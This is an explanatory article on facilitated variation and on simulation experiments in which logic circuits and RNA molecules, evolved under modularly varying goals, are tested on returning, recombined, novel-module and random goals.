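# How networks evolved under structured goals adapt to goals they have never met

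## What is facilitated variation, and why does it seem to need foresight?

Facilitated variation is the tendency of random genetic changes to produce potentially useful forms and functions because of how an organism develops and works. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart presented the theory in their 2005 book *The Plausibility of Life* and a shorter 2007 paper to explain how small, random mutations can give rise to complex innovations. Their explanation raises the question of how this tendency arose. An organism whose random mutations tend to be useful in new conditions looks prepared for those conditions, yet natural selection works only on what helps organisms survive and reproduce now. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon proposed that such readiness can evolve when environments change in a structured way, and they tested the proposal on simulated logic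 circuits and RNA molecules.

### Evolution toward a goal

An organism's genotype is its heritable code, and its phenotype is the structure or behavior that the code produces. Mutations change the genotype at random, but only in the sense that they occur regardless of whether they will help. Fitness measures how well an organism with a given phenotype survives and reproduces. Selection is the process by which genotypes that produce fitter phenotypes leave more copies in the next generation.

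Simulated populations evolve by the same steps. Each individual is a string of symbols, which a fixed rule translates into a phenotype, such as a folded molecule. The experimenter sets a goal by choosing a phenotype or function to reward and writing a formula that scores each individual by how close it comes. An individual that meets the goal exactly might score 1, and one that gets half of it right might score 0.5. High scorers supply more of the next generation, copying introduces a few random errors, and the program scores the new generation. Over many rounds, the population approaches the goal. The score depends only on the current goal, and no other step uses information about goals the experimenter may set later.

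But random mutations need not produce random phenotypes. If a separate gene set the length of each of an animal's four legs, nearly every mutation in these genes would leave one leg mismatched with the others. If a single gene set the length of all four, a mutation in it would lengthen or shorten them together, and the animal could still walk. The mutations are equally random in both cases, but the mapping from genotype to phenotype differs, and facilitated variation is a property of that mapping.

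### How an animal's construction makes mutations useful

In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) start from the observation that animals share a large set of core components: the molecules that copy DNA, move materials around the cell, carry signals between cells and lay out the axes of the body. Most of these arose before the Cambrian, the period more than 500 million years ago in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils, and they have hardly changed since. About 79 percent of mouse genes have counterparts outside the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, and 23 percent have counterparts in bacteria and similar cells. Actin, a protein of the cell's internal skeleton, is 91 percent identical in yeast and humans. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that evolution since the Cambrian has mostly changed regulation, meaning when, where and in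 what amounts an animal uses the old components, and that new traits come from new combinations of these components.

Most mutations in the working parts of a conserved core protein do harm, so a large share of the genome is closed to useful change. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that the core processes can barely change but have properties that make the regulation around them easy to change.

One such property is weak regulatory linkage. A process with weak linkage already contains its full response but suppresses it, and the triggering signal only removes the suppression. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported in 1924 that a small group of cells in the vertebrate embryo, the organizer, induces nearby cells to form the central nervous system. Decades later, biologists, who had assumed that the organizer sends detailed instructions, found that it secretes a few inhibitors. The nearby cells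 can form nervous tissue unaided but suppress this with their own inhibitory signal, which the organizer's secretions block. Because the organizer's signal carries so little information, evolution can move it, replace it or change its strength without redesigning the response. Sex determination is a simpler example. Temperature or crowding determines the sex of the young in some fish and reptiles, and a chromosome does in other vertebrates, but the downstream machinery is similar.

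Exploratory processes generate many outcomes, often at random, and keep the few that meet a need. For example, nerve fibers grow out from the central nervous system in excess. Those that happen to reach a muscle receive a protein that stabilizes them, and the others shrink back. Similarly, cells short of oxygen release signals that draw blood vessels toward them. Gerhart and Kirschner use these facts to explain how a forelimb could become a wing. A mutation that lengthens the bones does not require matching mutations in muscle, nerve and blood supply, because muscle cells take their positions relative to the bone wherever it is, nerves grow to the muscle, and vessels grow toward tissue that lacks oxygen.

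Finally, compartments keep a change in one place from causing damage in another. Midway through development, an insect embryo is divided into about 100 compartments and a vertebrate embryo into perhaps 200, each with its own combination of active control genes. Bone-forming cells in the chest make vertebrae with ribs, while equivalent cells in the neck make vertebrae without them. A compartment is a kind of module, a part whose elements are strongly connected to each other but only weakly connected to the rest. Modules limit pleiotropy, the effect of one mutation on several parts of the phenotype.

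### The finch's beak

The standard example is the beak of Darwin's finches. Some species have deep beaks that work like nutcrackers, and others have slender beaks that work like forceps. If each part varied independently, evolving from one shape to the other would take a long series of small mutations in the upper beak, lower beak, skull and jaw muscles, and selection would have to keep these parts matched to one another throughout.

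*Bmp4 and morphological variation of beaks in Darwin's finches* (2004), from Clifford Tabin's group, compared growth factors in finch embryos and found that deep, broad beaks go with stronger activity of the gene for Bmp4, a signaling protein. When the researchers raised Bmp4 in chicken embryos, which normally grow small pointed beaks, the beaks became more like the large ground finch's. Gerhart and Kirschner stress that the parts of the altered beak fitted one another and joined the head properly. The review *Morphogens in the evolution of size, shape and patterning* reports that Noggin, a protein that counteracts Bmp4, makes the chick's beak smaller. Another protein, calmodulin, affects beak length in a similarly coordinated way.

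The chick experiments establish that development can turn a change in one signal into a whole working beak. The evidence that finches evolved by mutations affecting that signal is weaker. A 2010 review, *The role of gene expression in ecological speciation*, pointed out that nobody had yet identified the mutations behind the finches' beaks or shown that Bmp4 accounts for inherited differences between them. Schneider (2024), in *Cellular, Molecular, and Genetic Mechanisms of Avian Beak Development and Evolution*, reports that comparisons of whole genomes have since implicated many genes, scattered across the genome. A change in one signal is therefore too simple an account of the genetics. The evidence that development coordinates the beak's parts is stronger. Schneider's laboratory transplanted neural crest cells, the embryonic cells that build the beak's skeleton, from quail into duck embryos.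 The duck's own jaw muscles then attached where a quail's would, and the hard tip of the beak, which grew from duck tissue, took the quail's shape. One population of cells can carry the pattern for the whole structure, and the surrounding tissues adjust to it.

### More variation, or better variation

Biologists discuss these matters using the term evolvability, which has two easily confused senses. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, a review of the field, define it as the ability to produce and maintain heritable variation, which concerns the amount of variation. Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner, in *The causes of evolvability and their evolution*, also require the variation to be adaptive. Parter and colleagues treat the capacity to generate new phenotypes and the fitness of those phenotypes in future environments as two components of evolvability, and note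 that most earlier studies had measured only the first.

Producing more variants does not necessarily mean producing more useful ones. A higher mutation rate gives the animal with four separate leg genes more variants per generation, but nearly all of them still limp. The animal with one shared gene may produce fewer variants yet benefit more from them. Facilitated variation concerns how useful variants are, which always depends on the conditions. This dependence makes the evolution of facilitated variation hard to explain.

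### The foresight puzzle

Two individuals can meet the present goal equally well even though one could reach some future goal with a single mutation and the other would need ten. Because their present fitness is the same, selection cannot favor the one closer to the future goal. If being closer lowers its present fitness at all, selection will favor the other. Draghi and Wagner (2008) describe this difficulty as an apparent conflict between selection for evolvability and the myopia of natural selection, since the benefits of evolvability lie in an unknown future.

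Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, raise a second difficulty. Selection cannot favor a structure for benefits it has not yet produced. It can favor a structure for past benefits, but those arose in conditions the population has already met, and doing well in them again is not innovation. An explanation that accounts only for readiness for past conditions therefore does not address the harder part of the problem, which is how populations adapt to new ones.

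Selection for evolvability is still possible. When the new goal arrives, the descendants of the ready individual will adapt first and may take over the population. But a mutation that alters only evolvability is selected indirectly, through its future effects. Andreas Wagner (2022) calls this "second order" selection, and it is weaker than selection on immediate effects. The ready lineage must also survive, and stay ready, until the goal changes. For such reasons, adaptive accounts of evolvability usually rely on selection among groups or lineages. Pélabon and colleagues know of no study that convincingly demonstrates direct selection for evolvability, and they allow that some of the relevant features, including modularity, may have arisen with little or no help from selection.

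Gerhart and Kirschner's explanation doesn't require selection for future benefits. Robust, adaptable and weakly linked processes help an individual cope with changes in temperature, food and its own tissues during its lifetime. Selection favored these processes for that immediate benefit, and the ease with which mutations can redirect them is a by-product. This explanation is plausible for very general capacities, such as the growth of blood vessels toward tissue that needs them. It doesn't explain as well why variation should favor one kind of future goal over another, or which histories should strengthen or weaken the effect.

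### Goals that share their parts

Parter and colleagues look for an explanation in the environment, which they observe does not change at random. An animal that moves to a new habitat must still digest food, avoid predators and reproduce, though each task takes a somewhat different form and the tasks come in new combinations. Cells in every tissue must adhere and exchange signals, and many kinds of proteins must bind to other molecules. If the future has the same underlying structure as the past, a population can become ready for it by adapting to each goal as it comes. Kounios and colleagues add that the future must share structure with the past without simply repeating it, since otherwise the idea would be trivial. Evolution might resemble learning in this sense. The process requires no foresight, but it prepares a population only to the extent that the future resembles the past.

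A canteen's menu illustrates what it means for goals to be structured. The canteen serves a set lunch of one soup and one main dish. The lunch is the goal, and the soup and main dish are subgoals, which the kitchen can prepare separately and reuse in other lunches. Every few weeks the menu changes, always to one of three lunches: tomato soup with fish, lentil soup with fish, or tomato soup with pasta. Goals that change from time to time but always combine the same subgoals are called modularly varying goals. Evolution under these goals is naturally compared with fixed-goal evolution, which corresponds to a canteen that always serves tomato soup with fish.

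Suppose the kitchen copes well with its changing menu. We would still need three different tests to find out what it has become good at.

The easiest test is the return of a known goal. After some weeks of lentil soup with fish, the canteen goes back to tomato soup with pasta. A kitchen that had frozen complete lunches on trays, one stack for each menu, would pass immediately, so success on this test is evidence only of memory.

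An example of a new-combination goal is a lunch of lentil soup with pasta. The kitchen has made both dishes, but never for the same lunch, so the frozen trays are no use. A kitchen with one station for soup and another for main dishes can serve the new lunch immediately, because either station can switch dishes without disturbing the other.

With a novel-module goal, one of the parts is itself new, such as the soup in a lunch of mushroom soup and fish. The kitchen has no recipe for the soup, so the soup station has to work one out. The fish can stay as it was, which makes the problem smaller than planning the whole lunch afresh. The kitchen keeps its division of the task and any general skill at soups the station has acquired. This is the hardest of the three tests, and a population could pass the other two and fail it.

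All these lunches belong to what Parter and colleagues call a language, the set of all goals that divide into parts in the same way as past goals. A stew in which soup, fish and pasta cook together in one pot is outside that language. Having two separate stations doesn't help the kitchen make the stew and may even make it harder.

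## How were circuits and RNA evolved under changing goals?

Testing whether structured change can prepare a population for the future requires goals that divide cleanly into parts and a full record of which goals the population has met. Parter and colleagues used two systems that provide both. They evolved logic circuits to perform a calculation and RNA molecules to fold into a given shape. Some populations evolved under modularly varying goals and others toward one fixed goal. They then changed the goal and compared how quickly the two kinds of population adapted.

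The method came from earlier work in Alon's laboratory. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, switched repeatedly between goals that combined the same subgoals, and found that modular networks evolved. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that such switching also shortened the time a random initial population needed to reach a given goal, with a larger speedup for harder goals. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, that speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long had about five times the speedup.

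### Circuits that compute a function

A logic circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and computes an output that is also 0 or 1. The circuits in this experiment have four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. They contain up to 12 gates, all of the type NAND ("not and"). A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 in every other case. NAND gates are enough to build any logical function, including the three that matter most here:

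- OR outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.
- XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if its two inputs differ.
- EQ ("equal") outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same.

Parter and colleagues chose XOR and EQ as subgoals because they are the hardest two-input functions to build from NAND gates. XOR, for example, takes four gates. If n is x NAND y, then x XOR y equals (x NAND n) NAND (y NAND n).

The genome is a string of 104 bits that specifies the wiring. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) describes a very similar circuit model in which 12 genes specify the inputs of the 12 gates and a thirteenth specifies where the circuit's output comes from. Eight bits per gene would account for all 104 bits. Each gate's gene could then hold two four-bit addresses, one for each input wire, and four bits are just enough to pick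 out one of 16 sources, which are the four circuit inputs and the 12 gates. A gate can also feed itself or an earlier gate, so some circuits oscillate instead of settling on an output.

A circuit's four inputs have 16 possible combinations of 0 and 1. Its phenotype is a truth table, which has one row for each combination and lists the circuit's output. The goal is also a truth table. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of rows in which its output matches the goal, so a circuit with 12 correct rows scores 0.75.

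### A change of goal, row by row

The main example starts from the goal G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). Its three parts are a function of x and y, a function of w and z, and a function that combines their results. The goal G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z) replaces the first XOR with EQ and keeps the rest. The 16 rows of the truth table fall into four groups of four.

| Inputs | Rows | Output for G1 | Output for G2 |
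|---|---|---|---|
| x and y differ, w and z differ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x and y equal, w and z differ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x and y differ, w and z equal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x and y equal, w and z equal | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When w and z differ, the second part outputs 1, so the OR outputs 1 whatever x and y are. When w and z are equal, the output depends only on the first part, where XOR and EQ always give opposite answers. The two goals therefore disagree in 8 of the 16 rows, and a circuit that computes G1 perfectly scores only 0.5 on G2.

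A circuit that always outputs 1, whatever its inputs, does better than that. It gets 12 of the 16 rows right under either goal and scores 0.75. Raw fitness can therefore be misleading, so Parter and colleagues compare populations using a normalized fitness, where 1 is a perfect solution and 0 is the average best score in a random population of the same size.

Although half the truth table changes, the wiring may need to change very little. Let a stand for x XOR y and b for w XOR z. With NAND gates, a OR b equals (a NAND a) NAND (b NAND b), so G1 takes 11 gates: four for each XOR and three for the OR. Moving one input wire of the last gate from (a NAND a) to a gives a NAND (b NAND b), which is exactly G2. If the addresses of the old and new inputs differ in a single bit, one mutation is enough. An evolved circuit need not use this layout. Many circuits that compute G1 have no such shortcut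 to G2, and selection toward G1 alone does not favor those that do.

The version with three goals adds G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z), which changes the other XOR to EQ. Each switch replaces one XOR with EQ or the reverse, so the goal changes from G1 to G2 or G3 and then back to G1. Parter and colleagues found similar results when they alternated the combining function between OR and AND.

### RNA molecules that fold into a shape

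RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotides (A, U, G and C). Some nucleotides pair with others along the same chain, which makes the chain fold back on itself. A paired stretch forms a stem, and a stem closed at one end by an unpaired loop is a hairpin. A molecule's secondary structure is the pattern of which positions pair with which.

In this model the genome is the nucleotide sequence and the phenotype is its secondary structure. A standard folding program computes the most stable structure, the one with the lowest free energy. The main goal, also labeled G1, is the cloverleaf shape of a yeast transfer RNA 76 nucleotides long. Parter and colleagues treat it as three modules: two plain hairpins and one with a bulge. Each alternative goal (G2, G3 and G4) replaces one hairpin with an open loop, a stretch of unpaired nucleotides.

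Fitness is 1 − d/B, where B is the length of the sequence and d is the distance between its structure and the goal. Each structure is represented as a branching tree, and d is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. For a molecule of 76 nucleotides, a distance of 19 gives a fitness of 0.75.

The goals are modular in different ways in the two systems. An RNA goal specifies the shape, so every molecule that meets it has the same separate hairpins. A circuit goal specifies only the outputs, so a circuit can compute G1 either with a separate group of gates for each part of the goal or with tangled wiring that uses the same gates for several parts. Fixed-goal evolution toward G1 produced tangled circuits. Under modularly varying goals, the circuits had two modules that mutations could rewire between XOR and EQ, and a third that computed the OR.

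### The algorithm and its control

Both systems start from random genomes and evolve by a genetic algorithm, the cycle of scoring, selection and mutation outlined earlier. After scoring each generation, the program draws parents at random, with repeats, and each individual's chance of being drawn rises exponentially with its fitness. In the circuit model, some pairs of selected genomes then exchange segments (recombination). In both systems, the program then mutates each position of each genome with a small, fixed probability. Under modularly varying goals, it also changes the goal every 20 generations.

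The main runs used these settings:

| Setting | Logic circuits | RNA molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 104 bits | 76 nucleotides |
| Population | 5,000 | 500 |
| Length of run | 100,000 generations | 100,000 generations |
| Recombination probability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average mutations per genome per generation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Time between goal switches | 20 generations | 20 generations |

In their 2009 circuit study, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues chose parents with probability proportional to e^(30F), where F is fitness. This makes selection strong. One more correct row multiplies a circuit's chance of being chosen by about 6.5, and a perfect circuit is about three million times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5.

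When the goal changes, evolution continues from the population's existing genomes. The scoring formula contains only the new goal, so any trace of earlier goals must be in the genomes. The control, fixed-goal evolution, uses the same algorithm but keeps G1 as the goal throughout. Parter and colleagues analyzed the runs that ended with a perfect score and reported similar conclusions when they included all runs. The circuit results also held without recombination.

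Goals changed every 20 generations, so a whole run had room for about 5,000 periods. Intervals across several orders of magnitude gave similar results. But if goals changed very rarely, the population would in effect face a series of fixed goals, and if they changed too fast, selection would not have time to build anything about them into the genome.

### What happened when known goals returned

Under modularly varying goals, populations evolved genomes within a few thousand generations that could adapt rapidly each time the goal switched. After that, a population often produced a perfect solution to the returning goal within a single generation, usually through only one or two mutations. These mutations still changed the phenotype substantially, altering about half of a circuit's truth table or opening a whole hairpin in an RNA molecule into a loop.

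Parter and colleagues compared varying-goal circuit populations directly with the fixed-goal control. They took fixed-goal populations that had evolved toward G1 and varying-goal populations from the end of their last G1 period, so both had just been under selection for the same function. They then set G2 or G3 as the goal and followed the best fitness in each population, in 30 simulations of each kind. The fixed-goal populations took roughly a dozen times as many generations to meet the new goal and needed about five times as many mutations on average. The pattern was similar for all six circuit goals they studied and for five RNA structures besides the cloverleaf.

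A rough calculation from the settings shows how the two differences are connected. Suppose all 5,000 circuits had the same genome. About half of their offspring would carry no mutation, and each of the 104 possible one-bit changes would appear alone in about 17 offspring. If one of these changes solves the returning goal, the population will almost certainly produce it in the next generation. A particular pair of changes would appear together about once in nine generations. A particular set of five would practically never appear at once, so the changes would have to accumulate in stages, and the intermediate circuits would have to survive selection.

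The varying-goal populations are unlikely to have kept G2 circuits in reserve while G1 was the goal. A G2 circuit scores 0.5 under G1, and selection this strong removes it almost immediately, so any that are present when the goal switches are probably fresh mutants of G1 circuits. Parter and colleagues also tested individual genomes directly. They generated every genome that differed from an evolved genome at one position, and recorded the best score among these neighbors for a goal other than the current one. For both circuits and RNA, genomes from varying-goal populations had neighbors that scored high on their past goals, while the neighbors of fixed-goal genomes scored significantly lower on the same goals.

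Genomes that meet the present goal equally well can differ in whether they are one mutation away from meeting another goal, and a population's history can determine which kind it evolves. The genome can therefore hold information about past goals, even though selection under the current goal never favors it. Parter and colleagues describe this as the organism remembering its past goals.

### Why fast return is evidence only of memory

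The comparison is uneven because only the varying-goal population has faced G2 before the final test. In a run with three goals, G1 is the goal in about half of the 5,000 periods, and G2 and G3 share the rest, so this population has faced G2 on the order of a thousand times. Its advantage shows that past selection for G2 left it better prepared for G2. This is the easiest test of adaptation, because a population that had only stored its solutions to past goals would also pass.

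A further experiment shows that such memory can exist without modular structure. When the goals were randomly chosen functions with no common parts, populations that switched between them typically found no good solution from which they could adapt quickly to both. But Parter and colleagues found some pairs of nonmodular goals whose solutions were only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between the goals of such a pair evolved to adapt rapidly at every switch, as populations under modular goals did. Their phenotypes were not modular, and they generally adapted very poorly to new goals. Rapid adaptation to known goals therefore does not show that a population has learned anything about how its goals are structured.

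*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review that covers these experiments, likewise reports that the evolved solutions adapt easily to goals used during evolution, but to unseen goals only if they have the same structure. Testing for generalization requires an unseen goal, and an obvious one to try is (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), a combination not among the three circuit goals.

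## Do the evolved systems adapt faster to unseen goals?

Systems evolved under structured goals often adapt faster to an unseen goal if it divides into parts in the same way as the past ones. Parter and colleagues tested three groups of unseen goals: new combinations of familiar parts, goals with one unfamiliar part, and random goals unrelated to the past. Circuits evolved under modularly varying goals adapted faster than fixed-goal circuits to new combinations and unfamiliar parts, but not to random goals. RNA molecules evolved under such varying goals adapted faster only to new combinations.

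### The language of the circuit goals

Every modularly varying goal in the circuit experiments has the form f(g(x,y), h(w,z)). The function g reduces x and y to one bit, h does the same for w and z, and f computes the output from these two bits. In G1, for example, g and h are both XOR and f is OR. Parter and colleagues define the goal language as the set of all functions of this form, where f, g and h can be any two-input functions.

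This definition would mean little if most functions fitted it, because almost any new goal would then count as related to the past. To count the functions that fit, lay out the truth table as a square. Each of the four combinations of x and y gets a row, each of the four combinations of w and z gets a column, and the 16 cells hold the outputs. Because g outputs a single bit, it sorts the rows into at most two groups, and all rows in a group must be identical. The function h sorts the columns in the same way. A function therefore belongs to the language exactly when its square has at most two distinct rows and at most two distinct columns. Four kinds of square meet this condition:

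- 2 squares have the same output in every cell.
- 14 squares have outputs that depend only on the row. Each row can be all 0s or all 1s, which gives 16 squares, but two of these are the constant squares already counted.
- 14 squares have outputs that depend only on the column, by the same reasoning.
- 490 squares have two distinct rows and two distinct columns. Four rows split into two groups in 7 ways, and so do four columns. The resulting two-by-two table has 10 fillings in which both the rows and the columns differ, and 7 × 7 × 10 = 490.

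The total is 520, or 0.8 percent of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs. Fink and Hannam (2021), in *Biological logics are restricted*, reached the same number by counting the ways a gene can depend on four other genes if they influence it only through two transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), each of which responds to two of the four. They confirmed by computer that the 4,096 possible choices of f, g and h yield only 520 different functions. Of these, 250 depend on all four inputs, as G1, G2 and G3 do.

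How closely a goal's outputs match G1's is a poor guide to whether the goal is in the language. G2 differs from G1 in half of its 16 outputs, and both are in the language. But if we change any single output of G1, the square has three distinct rows, and no choice of f, g and h can produce it.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

For example, a population might have evolved under G1, G2 and G3, which cover three of the four ways to place XOR or EQ on each side of an OR. The fourth, (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), is a new-combination goal. It differs from each of the other three in 8 of the 16 truth-table rows, so a perfect circuit for any past goal scores 0.5 on it.

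The 11-gate layout from the previous section shows how a population could nevertheless be ready for this goal. If a is x XOR y and b is w XOR z, the last gate of the G1 circuit computes (a NAND a) NAND (b NAND b). Moving one of its input wires to a gives G2, and moving the other to b gives G3. If both wires move, the gate computes a NAND b, which is the unseen goal. Selection has rewarded each move many times but never the two together. In a tangled circuit, the change that produces EQ on one side may disturb the other side, so the two moves may not combine this way.

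To test whether such readiness evolves, Parter and colleagues took the same two kinds of population as in the test with known goals, both just selected for G1, and gave them a new-combination goal. Individuals that meet G1 perfectly have the same phenotype in both populations, so they start with the same score on the new goal. Any difference in how fast the populations adapt has to come from their genomes.

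For RNA, three modules that can each be a hairpin or an open loop allow eight structures. G1 to G4 are four of these, leaving four unseen, which matches the number of new-combination goals Parter and colleagues tested. Over 15 simulations, the varying-goal populations adapted faster than the fixed-goal ones. The circuit populations behaved similarly.

Parter and colleagues also ran direct competitions in which they mixed equal numbers of fixed-goal and varying-goal genomes, set the new goal, and recorded whose descendants took over. Descendants of the varying-goal genomes won about 68 percent of the RNA competitions and about 75 percent of the circuit competitions. The RNA figure comes from 30 runs for each of the four goals, or about 82 wins in 120. If history made no difference, each side would win about half of the runs, and its share of 120 runs would rarely differ from 50 percent by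 more than 9 percentage points.

A memory of parts can explain these wins, whereas a memory of whole solutions can't easily do so because the populations had never encountered the goals. A population that has stored both versions of each part, and can switch each part without disturbing the others, is ready for every combination of them. Testing whether a population has learned anything more general than its stored parts requires a goal with a part it hasn't stored.

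### A part the population has never met

Parter and colleagues made novel-module goals for circuits by replacing an XOR or the OR in G1 with a two-input function that had not occurred in the population's history. For example, (x AND y) OR (w XOR z) has the same output as G1 in 10 of the 16 rows, so it is closer to G1 than the familiar G2 is. But in the past goals, all that mattered about x and y was whether they were equal. AND gives different outputs when both are 1 and when both are 0, which no past goal had required.

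The tests covered 20 such goals, with 30 simulations in each scenario. The varying-goal circuits adapted significantly faster, and their descendants won about 70 percent of the competitions. The advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal, measured by how many generations a population needed to solve it from scratch.

However, none of the new functions was harder to build than the XOR it replaced, because XOR and EQ are the hardest two-input functions to build from NAND gates. AND, for example, takes two gates, while XOR takes four. The tests therefore show that circuits can replace a familiar part with a new one that is no harder to build while the rest of the goal stays the same. They don't show how the circuits would adapt to a part harder than any they had evolved before.

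For RNA, the language consists of structures whose modules fold independently and occupy the same stretches of the genome as the modules of past goals. Parter and colleagues tested goals within this language that contained novel modules, and found no significant difference between populations evolved under varying goals and those evolved under a fixed goal.

They suggest that the effect is weaker in RNA because the two systems have different kinds of modularity. Every molecule that meets an RNA goal has separate modules, whereas modular circuits are rare and tend to evolve only under modularly varying goals. The circuit experiments therefore compare modular designs with non-modular ones. In the RNA experiments, both groups of molecules have the same separate hairpins, so evolving under varying goals makes less difference.

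This explanation also fits the difference between the two RNA results. If a separate module helps a population work out an unfamiliar part, fixed-goal molecules have that advantage too. They lack the stored alternative for each hairpin, the open loop, which helps with new combinations but not with a shape that has never occurred before. On this reading, the RNA molecules could recombine stored parts, and only the circuits could do more than that.

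### Goals outside the language

Another possible explanation for the circuit results is that varying-goal circuits are easier to change, in which case they would adapt faster to any new goal, whether or not it resembled past ones. To test this, Parter and colleagues chose 35 goals from randomly generated truth tables, all outside the language and about as difficult as the novel-module goals. Matching difficulty matters because the advantage on novel-module goals depended on it, so very easy random goals could have hidden a real advantage.

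On these goals, the varying-goal circuits adapted no faster than the fixed-goal circuits, and the two were equally likely to win the competitions. For randomly picked goals in general, Parter and colleagues report that varying-goal populations adapted as slowly as fixed-goal ones, or more slowly. The advantage was therefore specific to goals that resembled past goals in structure, since a general gain in flexibility would have sped up adaptation to random goals too.

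### Is it the variation or the shared structure?

A fixed-goal population has neither a changing goal nor goals with common parts, so comparing it with a varying-goal population cannot show which of these matters. Change alone might help, because a new goal can dislodge a population stuck at a local fitness maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. Kashtan and colleagues (2007) gave this as part of the reason modularly varying goals speed up evolution. In their experiments, as summarized in the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), modularly varying goals generally gave a large speedup, while randomly varying goals did so only sometimes. But those experiments measured how quickly a random population reached a goal it was trained on, so they are evidence about search speed rather than readiness for unseen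 goals.

The relevant control for unseen goals is a population whose goals varied without sharing modules. As the previous section described, such populations usually found no good solution. Populations that evolved under some exceptional pairs of goals could switch rapidly between the two, but they retained only a memory of those goals and generally adapted very poorly to new ones.

The 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues shows why random goals so rarely work. Its evolving system is an N × N matrix A that turns an input vector v into the output Av. A goal is a list of inputs and their desired outputs. When N = 3 and a goal has two input-output pairs, each row of A has three unknown numbers and must satisfy two linear equations, one from each pair. This leaves one direction free, so for each row, the values that satisfy the goal form a line in three-dimensional space.

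Two random goals impose four equations on the same three numbers. In general no solution satisfies all four, so the two goals' lines of solutions don't meet. When the goal alternates, the system moves back and forth around the place where the lines are closest, which is usually a poor solution for both goals. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion". Modular goals avoid it because a single matrix, with zeros wherever a connection would cross between modules, satisfies or nearly satisfies all of them, so their lines meet at that matrix or pass close to it.

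Lines can also cross by coincidence. If the vectors in two nonmodular goals happen to be linearly dependent in the right way, some nonmodular matrix satisfies both goals, and evolution finds it quickly. This resembles the exceptional pairs in the circuit experiments, and it suggests why memory of such a pair does not help with a new goal. The line of a third random goal would pass near the crossing point only by chance, whereas the line of a new goal with the same modules can be expected to pass near the modular matrix.

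The evidence therefore suggests that shared structure is the cause, and that variation exposes selection to it. But the comparison is incomplete, because Parter and colleagues never tested their nonmodular populations on a related goal. They note that facilitated variation toward novel goals is hard to define for nonmodular histories, which have no language from which to draw those goals. Goals can share a regularity other than a division into parts. For example, 32 functions of four inputs depend only on how many of the inputs are 1. Evolving a population under several of these functions and then testing it on another would show whether any shared regularity is enough or whether modularity is special.

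### How large is the advantage, and over what?

Varying-goal genomes won 68 to 75 percent of the competitions, so fixed-goal genomes still won between a quarter and a third. A win rate also does not measure speed, since a small but consistent lead can produce the same share of wins as a large one. When known goals returned, fixed-goal circuits needed about a dozen times as many generations as varying-goal circuits. The figures are not on the same scale, but varying-goal populations benefited more dependably when a past goal returned than when they met an unseen one.

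The size of any such advantage also depends on the control. The fixed-goal populations had evolved toward G1 alone for up to 100,000 generations, which may have made them unusually hard to redirect. If so, part of the gap comes from their long specialization rather than from the other populations' varied history. Testing a third set of circuits that computed G1 but had evolved toward it only briefly would help separate the two effects.

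Networks evolved under a fixed goal can also adapt quickly to a new one. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks on a task that combined a left part, L, and a right part, R. They selected some networks for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection cost. The goal stayed the same during this stage, yet the networks selected for low connection cost became significantly more modular. When the goal then changed from L AND R to L OR R, these networks adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65. When the goal changed from L OR R to L AND R, they took 12 generations and the others took 222.5.

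These were novel-module goals under the classification used here, because the function that joined the two parts was new to the networks. The roughly twentyfold gap on an unseen goal arose without any history of changing goals, so modularly varying goals can prepare networks for unseen goals but are not required. Parter and colleagues therefore showed an advantage over only one kind of fixed-goal evolution, and that advantage might have been much smaller against fixed-goal circuits evolved under a penalty for wiring.

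### Who decides what counts as the same language?

Parter and colleagues chose both the past goals and the definition of which unseen goals count as related to them. They acknowledge that the main problem in testing for generalization is defining which novel goals belong to the same context as the past ones. A handful of past goals is not enough to define that context. G1, G2 and G3 belong to the language of 520 functions, but also to a much smaller set of 16 functions whose output depends only on whether x equals y and whether w equals z. A population could adapt to the regularities of the smaller set and gain no advantage on goals in the rest of the language.

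The novel-module tests are imperfect evidence on this question because their win rate of about 70 percent combines two kinds of goals. Replacing an XOR with AND produces a goal outside the smaller set, while replacing the OR produces one inside it. The 20 goals included both kinds.

Whether a goal counts as a new combination of familiar modules or as one with a novel module can depend on notation. The function (x XOR y) NOR (w XOR z) is identical to (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), so a circuit evolves toward the same truth table whichever way the goal is written. But if a population's earlier goals included XOR, EQ, OR and AND but never NOR, the first form has a novel module, while the second only recombines familiar ones.

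Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, credit the 2008 experiments by Parter and colleagues with showing that generalization is possible "in specific cases", but argue that regularities shared by past environments do not necessarily make a population more evolvable in new ones. Measuring the speed of adaptation gives selection time to work toward the new goal, so they add a stricter test, which examines the phenotypes an evolved system produces from random genetic variation before any such selection. This test has the same problem of definition, because they too chose the family of patterns that counts as related.

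The results for the 35 random goals partly answer the objection. The scoring formula did not define the language, yet the advantage appeared only for goals in the language and not for the random goals outside it. The boundary therefore corresponds to something in the evolved circuits. But a random function differs from the past goals in almost every respect, so the test cannot show where the boundary lies.

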